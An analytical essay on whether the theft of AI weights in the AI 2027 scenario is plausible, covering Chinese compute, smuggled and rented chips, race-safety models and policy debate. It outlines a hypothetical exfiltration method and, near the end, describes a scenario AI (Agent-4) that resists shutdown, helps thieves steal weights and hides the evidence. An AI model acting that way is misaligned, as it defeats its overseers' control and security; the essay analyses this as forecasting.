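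Much of the variation probably comes from what each estimate counts as Chinese. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the main American cloud providers held about 80%, which would be close to 16 times the Chinese share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled and rented chips, and estimates that China can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about an eighth of the world's total.

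*AI 2027* assumed that China would keep about 12%, which was close through 2025. Keeping that share looks harder in 2026 and 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly.

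*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised Dean's forecast for almost ignoring Chinese chip production. It pointed to a Huawei system that connects 384 chips and could in principle rival Nvidia's hardware. Epoch's estimates suggest that Dean was right about the quantity of Chinese chips, but the Huawei system still matters because it could hold stolen weights in memory. Each chip has 128 gigabytes, so one system has about 49 terabytes, enough for 16 copies of the three-terabyte Agent-2 file.

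Chinese chips are also better suited to running a stolen model than to training a new one. When a model generates answers, a chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's new 950DT, but the two may be equal in memory speed per dollar. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But Huawei will probably make only about 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026.

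### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

China therefore still depends heavily on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

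Licensed sales could matter even more. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls Nvidia's H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for sale to China. The Trump administration announced the approval in December 2025, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying the chip to protect its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) also reported that shipments had stalled.

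*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Institute for Progress calculations of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling and ten times as much with it. If Washington allowed exports of more advanced chips, the ratio could fall to about two to one. These ratios cover only new chips, so they cannot be compared directly with ratios of the countries' existing compute.

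Renting is the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. American rules restrict the sale of the best chips to Chinese companies but let them rent the same chips abroad. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Nobody knows how much compute China rents in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it at the equivalent of 670,000 to nine million H100s.

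Rented chips would probably be less useful for a stolen model. Loading Agent-2 onto someone else's servers would risk discovery, and Washington could press the owner to cut off access. In the scenario, DeepCent avoids even Chinese data centres that lack strong security. If this caution also ruled out foreign data centres, much less compute could be available for stolen weights than for ordinary training.

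### Has China pooled its compute?

DeepCent can have half of OpenBrain's compute only if China puts most of its chips into one project. The AI Futures Project assumes that China has 15% of the world's advanced compute and gives two-thirds of it to a national effort, while American compute stays scattered. In 2025 it estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

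In the scenario, this pooling begins in mid-2026, but there is little public evidence that it has happened. 80,000 Hours describes an industry of separate technology giants and start-ups. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports government-led building across different regions, which is hard to reconcile with a single national site. Companies also still announce their own projects. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-weight model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible.

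China's data centres look small beside the one in the scenario. On Dean's figures, China would have the equivalent of about 4.8 million H100s at the start of 2027, and putting 40% of that at Tianwan would mean about 1.9 million there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. China has other data centres and could link several of them or hide one, but a single site on the scenario's scale would be more than 20 times as large as Horinger at 81,000.

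China could have had a very large project if it had pooled its chips earlier. Two-thirds of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is about 1.9 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million. A national Chinese project might have matched OpenAI at that point, though it would have had to use rented and smuggled chips. OpenAI also used about half of its compute to serve customers, which a state project might not need to do.

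American companies are also concentrating compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. Under the emergency plan in *AI 2027*, the US government could raise OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50%, leaving DeepCent with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years. By the same rule, twice the compute is worth about four to seven months. The scenario's six-month gap before the theft is therefore reasonable if China has pooled its chips. A single Chinese company in late 2026 is probably closer to the last column of the table above, with a tenth of the leader's compute or less.

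### Does a shortage of chips make stolen weights more valuable?

RAND's account of the chip shortage suggests that stolen weights would be worth less to China. It compares compute to factory equipment: a country with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many of them or try out many new designs. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models. If China already has enough compute for a flagship training run, stealing the weights would save it a run it could have done itself, and it would still lack the compute to run many copies of the model or many experiments.

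The opposite argument is that a stolen model is most valuable to someone who could not have trained it. A company with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute would need all its chips for 20 months to repeat Agent-2's training, and the result would be badly out of date. With the stolen weights, it could within weeks be running 25,000 copies on 6% of its chips.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different amounts of compute. Stolen weights are nearly useless to a thief with too few chips to run them. A thief with as much compute as OpenBrain would save about two months of full-time training. The thief that saves the most time is one that can run the model comfortably but would need years to train it. Real Chinese companies seem closer to that position than DeepCent does.

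The value of stolen weights depends just as much on what the thief uses them for. A tenth of the compute might be enough for hacking. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department sees a critical advantage in running thousands of copies of Agent-2 at once to find and exploit weaknesses, and a rival with 25,000 copies could do the same. But that rival would soon run short of compute for experiments and further training if it were racing to build the next model.

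The theft spares DeepCent a training run of four to 11 months in a year when such a delay would be very damaging. But afterwards it still has only half as much compute as OpenBrain for everything else.

### How fast the stolen model loses value

OpenBrain soon has better models than the stolen Agent-2, with Agent-3 in March and Agent-4 by September. The table assumes that DeepCent keeps using the original Agent-2, which triples the speed of research at a company with OpenBrain's staff and chips. It compares that speed-up with the one OpenBrain gets from its newest model. It also shows how long OpenBrain would need to make 14 ordinary months of progress, which was DeepCent's lag before the theft in the earlier calculation.

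| Date in 2027 | OpenBrain's multiplier | Agent-2's multiplier as a share of OpenBrain's | Time OpenBrain needs for 14 ordinary months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 100% | 4.7 months |
| March | 4 | 75% | 3.5 months |
| June | 10 | 30% | 1.4 months |
| August | 25 | 12% | 17 days |
| September | 50 | 6% | 8 days |

In August the stolen model still triples the speed of research, as it did in February, but it has lost most of its value in the race because OpenBrain now has a much better one. It also takes more compute to run than OpenBrain's newer models. Dean expects the average size of OpenBrain's research models to fall from ten trillion weights early in the year to five trillion in the third quarter, even as they improve. If the compute needed to run each copy falls in proportion, DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's compute, could run only 62,500 copies of the old model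 for every 250,000 of OpenBrain's new one.

DeepCent slows this decline by training Agent-2 further, and its multiplier reaches 10 by August. But the theft doesn't supply the compute for further training. The extra 10^28 operations that Dean attributes to Agent-3 would take OpenBrain one month with all its chips, DeepCent two months, and a company with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute ten months. A shortage of chips therefore makes stolen weights go out of date faster, unless the thief can steal again.

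The head start also ends once the thief would have built an equally good model anyway. If DeepCent would have stayed six months behind without the theft, it would have matched February's Agent-2 with its own model by August. Chinese companies in 2026 were matching American models after about four to eight months, so a stolen copy of the best American model would have put them ahead of their own schedule for roughly that long. They would still keep anything they learned or built with it during that time.

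## Would a theft change decisions even if it barely changed the lead?

If China had too few chips to do much with a stolen model, the theft would hardly shorten the American lead. It could still change American decisions, because leaders can only estimate China's progress and act on that estimate.

### What a discovered theft tells leaders

Beliefs about the lead vary widely, even among well-informed people. PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. 'leading China by a lot' in AI?* collects several from around January 2026. President Trump claimed three times that month that the United States was far ahead. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis put Chinese models six months behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected a Chinese company to match each leading American model in six to 18 months. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had called China "nanoseconds" behind.

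Impressions of the lead also change with each model release. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. An official who checked the index in July would have thought China much closer than one who checked it two months later. Neither government can be sure what models the other country is keeping secret.

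A discovered theft is better evidence that the rival is hostile than that it is capable or close, though it seems to show all three. It is good evidence of hostility because China risks retaliation by stealing the model. In *AI 2027*, the theft "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race". It also shows that China's spies and hackers are capable, but it reveals little about its AI researchers. It is even weaker evidence that China is close. DeepCent has a copy of Agent-2, but Americans don't learn from the theft how many copies DeepCent can run or how soon it could build a successor.

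Officials may conclude that the US has lost its lead when most of it remains, and the theft makes this mistake harder to correct. In AI 2027, China tightens its secrecy after the theft, so by October, when the oversight committee hears that DeepCent is two months behind, the US government has had no informant in the Chinese project for about five months.

### A model of safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of how a narrow lead can make a developer less careful. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

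Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its chance of success would then also be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). Cutting safety to win is not worthwhile as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*. The leader chooses the highest level that meets this condition:

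leader's safety = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose that dropping every precaution would save a team ten months. A six-month lead is then Δ = 0.6, and a two-month lead is Δ = 0.2. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader six months ahead chooses a safety of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 and runs a 25% risk of disaster. A leader two months ahead chooses 0.25 and runs a 75% risk, while a leader eight months ahead chooses total safety.

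The *e* in this formula comes from the second team's decision, so the result depends on how badly the follower wants to stop the leader from winning. A discovered theft can therefore raise the risk without changing the lead. A leader six months ahead chooses total safety if it thinks the follower's enmity is 0.6, but accepts a 25% risk if the theft leads it to raise that estimate to 0.8.

The leader may also be wrong about the size of its lead. The table extends the example to this case, with enmity still at 0.8 and a follower that knows the true gap.

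| True lead | Lead the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Six months | 0.75 | Leader | 25% |
| Six months | Two months | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| Two months | Two months | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| Two months | Six months | 0.75 | Follower | 45% |

The second row is like a theft that alarms Washington but does little for DeepCent. The leader triples the risk of disaster to hold off a rival that could not have won. The last row is like an effective theft that nobody detects. The leader stays careful and loses, because the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.55. Even so, a disaster is less likely than if the leader had known how close its rival was.

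Armstrong and colleagues find more generally that information can be dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters much more than willingness to take risks. The table gives their risk formulas for *n* teams and the resulting risks for two teams.

| What teams know | Safety chosen (at most 1) | Risk if *e* = 1 and µ = 2 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 |
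|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ ÷ (*e* × *n*) | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | Own capability ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ ÷ *e* (leader) | 42% | 67% |

If a team knows nothing about its position, dropping a precaution only slightly improves its chance of winning, but a team that knows a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to drop precautions. Complete ignorance is always safest in the model. However, the last column shows that when enmity and µ are low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

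As its authors acknowledge, the model gives all teams the same enmity, ignores uncertain information and skips the process by which teams react to one another. Its teams also cannot pause, negotiate or sabotage a rival. They all agree on how dangerous their AI is, but OpenBrain's staff disagree about this in October 2027.

Newer models fill some of these gaps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a company's in-house progress only after a delay. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up. This resembles what happens after the theft in *AI 2027*, when China becomes more secretive.

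A rival's intentions can matter even when neither country has a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each country 3 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, the racer gets 3 points and the other gets 0. Racing therefore earns a country one extra point if its rival is also racing, and no extra points otherwise. This makes the expected gain from racing equal to the chance that the rival is racing. Discovering a theft would lead most officials to raise their estimate of that chance.

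In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Paired players repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more but added to their own risk of a setback. The researchers had planned to test whether the size of this risk and the players' attitudes to risk explained their choices, and found support for neither.

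They then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next move. When a player was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Being ahead seemed to make players more careful, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. This fits the idea that a rival's aggressive act can matter apart from its effect on the lead. But it is weak evidence about governments, because the players risked only their own winnings.

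### The October 2027 vote with a longer lead

Opponents of a slowdown are right that it would cost America a two-month lead, since DeepCent has caught up by December in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain has Safer-2, a model that is both transparent and aligned, by January 2028, about three months after the vote. But if DeepCent gained a month on OpenBrain in each of those three months, America would still have been three months ahead if it had started with a six-month lead, and five months ahead if it had started with an eight-month lead.

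The committee could not know in October that the work would take three months rather than much longer. A simple rule shows how this uncertainty affects the choice. Suppose that carrying on would certainly preserve the lead and that a pause would remove the danger from the AI. A pause is then the better choice if:

chance that the pause loses the lead × *e* < chance of disaster from carrying on

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats the decision as a choice between pausing and racing, and assigns racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk and an enmity of 0.8, pausing is better if the chance of losing the lead by pausing is below about 19%. With a two-month lead and three months of work to do, losing the lead is almost certain, and only members who put the risk of disaster above 80% should vote to pause. A chance below 19% is conceivable with a six-month lead and more likely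 with an eight-month lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they find falling behind a rival unacceptable.

The committee in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* doesn't follow this rule, since public pressure and fear of misalignment are enough to win a majority for slowing down with a lead of only two months. A lead of six or eight months would have made slowing down easier to argue for, because members would have less fear of losing, but it would also have given them more hope of a decisive victory and so a reason to carry on. In the race ending, the lead has grown to three months by November, and the committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of beating China.

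The argument that a pause would hand China the lead would therefore be much weaker if the US were six months ahead, and weaker still at eight, unless the safety work seemed likely to take most of a year. The change could easily have swung the two votes that separate the endings, but it would not have guaranteed a slowdown.

### Pressure from American rivals

OpenBrain would have competitors even if China had no AI companies. *AI 2027* puts the other American companies three to nine months behind it, and their releases affect its decisions. In early 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors match its previous public model. No theft is needed to explain its decision in July 2027 to release the cheaper version of Agent-3, which is a response to new American models. OpenBrain gives outside evaluators only a week to test the model and releases it even though their first results suggest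 that it is extremely dangerous.

American rivals matter less to the October vote than DeepCent does. Nobody in the debate mentions them, and the government can restrain them by law, as it does in the slowdown ending. It can't do that to DeepCent. Domestic competition therefore puts more pressure on a company acting alone than on a committee that includes government officials.

The pressure would be greater if the American companies were closer together. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a version of the story in which two American companies enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project, which published it, thought this fitted the industry at the start of 2026. It also fits the ranking in The Korea Times, where newer models from four American companies had overtaken Kimi K3 by mid-September, so the leading American company's closest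 competitor was another American company.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close American rival can reduce the effect of a theft on the leader's safety. Suppose again that dropping all precautions saves ten months. Without an American rival, a theft that brings China, with an enmity of 0.8, from six months behind to two cuts the leader's safety from 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. An American rival one month behind, with an enmity of only 0.2, would already limit safety to 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, so the same theft would cut it only from 0.5 to 0.25.

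### Race arguments and talks in 2026

American politics offers a partial test, because no theft of weights was publicly known as of early October 2026. In June 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, estimated that China was three to six months behind. He warned that tight regulation could cede the AI market to China, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. 80,000 Hours reports that he still concluded "every month counts" when his estimate had grown to six to nine months.

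One reason may be that Sacks defines winning the race as the United States remaining the dominant power of the 21st century, as he said in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. That goal has no clear end point, so almost any lead can seem too short. But 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every month of lead matters.

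Others draw the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that at an October forum Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months and cautioned that efforts to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety. A six-month lead can support either policy, depending on how dangerous a person thinks the technology is.

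In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and cooperation between companies and between countries. Two weeks later CBS News reported that Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes". Neither man's case depended on a stolen model, and the argument for racing was already strong enough to shape policy when the gap between the US and China was about half a year.

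The two governments still held talks after accusations of theft. In April the Trump administration promised to act against foreign companies that exploit American models and singled out China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). In May Trump went to Beijing for a summit where AI and semiconductors were central topics, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

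Much the same happened in September, when American agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Nick Andersen, the acting head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.

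China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. In the same statement, it repeated that it was willing to hold government talks on AI, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). About two weeks later, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to an AI dialogue.

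A theft of weights would strain relations more than the distillation accusation did. The American agencies accused companies, and thought only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders order the theft themselves. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington was also already planned before the September accusation, and an agreement to talk is far from an agreement to slow down. But even in the scenario, American diplomats are considering an arms-control treaty six months after the theft. China's overtures fail, and the reason given is that Washington would rather extend its lead.

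## Did the forecasters need the theft, or choose it for the story?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had reasons to expect someone would steal a leading American model, so they would probably have included a theft even if it had not helped the plot. They had more freedom to choose when it would happen, whether the Americans would notice and whether China would steal again.

### How the group wrote the scenario

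According to *AI 2027*, the group wrote the story in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and wrote it again. They arrived at the race ending without aiming for a particular one. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

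Kokotajlo gave more detail in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). When the group reached the stranger parts of 2027, they stopped writing and ran war games. They took ideas from the games but did not copy any game's plot. In one game, players suggested having AIs invent reliable lie detectors, which would let American and Chinese leaders check that the other side was keeping a treaty. The group also asked think-tank staff, congressional staffers and AI policy experts what they expected to happen in politics, but nobody knew, so the group picked a best guess.

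Scott Alexander joined towards the end. The group had a draft in December 2024, and he spent part of the next few months rewriting it to be more engaging. Kokotajlo told Sun that the events were still the group's best guess about the future, and that the group had not set out to entertain or prove a point. If so, Alexander may have made the account of the theft more exciting, but he probably didn't add the theft for excitement.

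Writing the scenario in chronological order also makes it harder to include an event just to set up a later one, though still possible, because by the second attempt the group knew roughly where the first had led. The group warns that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, when AI starts to speed up AI research and they can no longer simply extend existing trends. The theft comes less than two months into that period.

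### Why the group expected a theft

Dean justifies forecasting the theft mainly by arguing that American companies will not secure their models in time. He applies RAND's five-level security scale separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets. For weights, a company is at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching kind of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. The table shows Dean's forecast for OpenBrain.

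| Security level | Attacker the company can stop | Attacker's budget | When OpenBrain has reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Up to $10,000 | December 2024 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million | December 2026 |
| 4 | Routine operations by state agencies | Up to $10 million | August 2027 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | December 2027 |

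In February 2027, OpenBrain is prepared for attacks by criminals but not by a state. China can mount the most expensive kind of operation, with about 1,000 specialists.

Dean also cites a poll that the group took at a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 30 participants, 27 answered, and 21 of those (78%) agreed that some state would probably steal the weights of a leading AI model from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. At the same workshop, 17 of 27 agreed that no company would reach level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Only six thought the government could get a company to that level within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion.

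The poll is stronger evidence for a theft in general than for the one in the scenario. Its statement covers theft by any state from any leading American company by the end of 2029, whereas in the scenario China steals the world's best model in early 2027. The 78% is the share of people who thought a theft likely, not the probability of one. People who attend a workshop on AI security may also worry about theft more than other experts do.

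In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disagrees with people who believe that companies cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He accepts that attackers have large advantages, since they have many ways in and need only one to work. But he thinks protecting weights in particular is a good goal and sometimes worth the trade-offs.

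The group also worked out how the thieves might do it. An insider with administrator access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives them control of servers that run Agent-2. The thieves then get the encryption keys that protect the model through a side channel, which is information a chip leaks as it operates. They wait for a routine update and take about 4% of the model file from each of 25 servers. Each server sends its piece of roughly 100 gigabytes at under one gigabyte a second, which takes a couple of minutes. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

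These numbers are consistent. If all 25 servers sent their pieces at once, they would use up to a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity of about 100 gigabytes a second, which a monitor might well notice. If they took turns, the whole three-terabyte file would take about 50 minutes at a gigabyte a second, leaving time to spread out the transfers. Dean puts the leading model in December 2026 at eight terabytes, which would take over two hours in turns, so some servers would have to send at the same time. The plan shows that a theft is feasible, but not that China would attempt one in that month.

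The discovery of the theft has weaker support than the theft itself. In January 2025 the group asked ten people how likely the US government would be to learn within a month that a state had stolen a leading model in 2027, and their answer was 46.9%. Dean raised this slightly because the government pays closer attention to AI companies in the scenario, so he expected it to find out. The retaliation against DeepCent and the arrival of military staff at OpenBrain both follow from a discovery that those polled thought slightly less likely than not.

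### One theft or several?

The forecasters could also have chosen a different date or number of thefts. According to *AI 2027*, Agent-1 could have sped up Chinese research by nearly 50% in early 2026, while Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research a year later. China therefore stands to gain more by waiting, but the forecasters could reasonably have had it steal Agent-1 instead.

After AI 2027 was published, one reader called it naive to think that China could steal OpenBrain's weights only once or twice, especially since a rival might also distil the models from their answers to users. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that a later theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that the decision to include only one theft had been a "toss up". The team member's main reasons for stopping at one were that OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another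 theft much harder and slower, and that China would be only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the extra cost.

The second reason is weak on its own. In the earlier estimate that included the theft of Agent-2, DeepCent was 1.4 months behind at the end of August 2027, which amounted to 28.5 ordinary months of progress. The theft had closed a gap of 14 ordinary months. An instant theft of OpenBrain's best model in August would therefore have given China about twice as much research as the first theft did.

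The two reasons are much stronger together. A footnote in the scenario says that OpenBrain's closure of high-bandwidth connections would make a similar theft of Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, take more than three months. By then a company two months behind would already have a comparable model of its own. More generally, if the lag stays about the same:

gain from a theft in months = follower's lag − age of the stolen model when it arrives

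A theft that takes three months saves China three months if it is six months behind, but is pointless if it is only two months behind, because China would reach the same level sooner on its own. So a second theft makes little sense in AI 2027 partly because the first one succeeded. If China had not stolen Agent-2, it would have had a much better reason to spend three months stealing Agent-3.

The early commenter who thought a thief might need only Agent-2's solutions also doubted that copying would take so long. Companies have been moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves may be able to compress a model further before sending it. Ten terabytes in three months is about 110 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take nine days to copy. A set of worked solutions as large as the one DeepSeek used to distil R1, about 16 gigabytes, would take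 less than four hours.

This commenter now expects that China would have stolen the results of OpenBrain's reinforcement learning again, from Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. They still found a single theft plausible, but less likely. They also noted that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes strong in December 2027, which leaves time for only a few operations of a month or more. Banerjee, writing about model theft in general in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, is similarly uncertain. He thinks attackers might have only "one chance", but would not be surprised if they had many, because security is hard.

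Suppose thefts occur independently at a constant average rate, with a 75% chance of at least one between the November 2024 workshop and the end of 2029. The expected number of thefts in that period would be −ln(0.25), or about 1.4. The chance of at least one by the end of February 2027 would be 46%, which makes the scenario's date early but reasonable. The chance of two or more by the end of 2029 would be 40.3%, so if at least one theft occurs by then, the chance of another is about 54% (40.3 ÷ 75).

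The 75% figure is only an illustration, and real thefts would not be independent. OpenBrain would tighten its security after the first, making a second less likely, but thieves who had succeeded once would have learned something about how to get in. The calculation does not support treating a single theft as the default assumption.

If China kept trying to steal models, preventing the February theft would matter less than it seems, because a later theft could take its place. In that case, AI 2027 may also underestimate how close the race could become. For example, a stolen copy of Agent-4 in September could have brought DeepCent almost level with OpenBrain just before the October vote.

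### Does the China plot overwhelm the warning?

Another critic had almost the opposite complaint, that the scenario has too much about China. This critic argued that thriller material about the arms race drowns out the argument about safety, possibly because one of the writers had rewritten the text to be more entertaining. The Chinese AI is also misaligned in both endings, while an American AI might turn out well, so readers could conclude that making AI safe and beating China are the same goal.

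The critic's main evidence was an interview with Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the scenario. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

One defender replied that the endings support the opposite conclusion, because China refuses to pause in both and people survive only in the one where the American committee slows down anyway. Another considered it an achievement that Vance did not immediately dismiss a pause in the interview, since officials in Washington had seen technology as a contest with China for more than a decade before AI 2027. The critic answered that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and keeping up with China, the pause will lose "100 times out of 100".

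The defenders are right about what happens in the story, but the complaint is about what readers remember. Vance's reply is consistent with both views and has little to do with the theft. He worried that China would keep developing AI during an American pause, which it could do with models it had built itself.

The theft does affect which country looks like the aggressor. It gives the February 2027 chapter its title, and the American cyberattacks on DeepCent appear as retaliation. In Dean's supplement, both countries are making small attempts at sabotage in 2026, so a reader who skips it would get a more one-sided impression than the forecast supports. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but not evidence that a theft is unlikely.

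Alexander does not seem to regard the theft as one of the project's main lessons. His *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists what changed his mind during the project, including the early importance of AI hacking, how fast robots might transform industry, and the danger of AIs communicating in ways people can't read. It never mentions the stolen weights. Alexander does worry that China might do something desperate, such as attacking American data centres, if the United States were about to reach superintelligence three months before China, but he assumes this small gap and doesn't ask what produced it.

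He also considers removing another disputed element, AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. He thinks the scenario would not change much without it, because so many other things lead to the same result. He makes no such claim about the theft.

### Other scenarios with and without the theft

The AI Futures Project's 2026 version of the story keeps the theft of Agent-2. DeepCent is more than six months behind when China steals the model, much as in the original. The two main changes are that two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The writers kept the timeline the same because changing too many things at once "would muddy the analysis". They may have kept the theft for the same reason, so we can't infer much from it about whether they think a close race requires one.

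This version makes much more use of stolen weights. DeepCent adapts Agent-2 for release as Deep-1, so China's leading AI descends directly from the stolen model, whereas DeepCent-1 in AI 2027 is China's own. A second theft follows in October. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, and when it expects to be shut down, it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and hides the evidence. Deep-1 learns from the stolen copy and soon almost matches it. The United States then shuts down Agent-4 and, by early November, has fallen behind China for the first time.

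Here the second theft is almost necessary for China's lead. Without it, DeepCent would have had to catch up through its own research while OpenBrain's rivals continued theirs. The second theft also exposes a weakness in the case for only one theft, because slower connections and better monitoring do little if the AI doing the monitoring would help the thieves.

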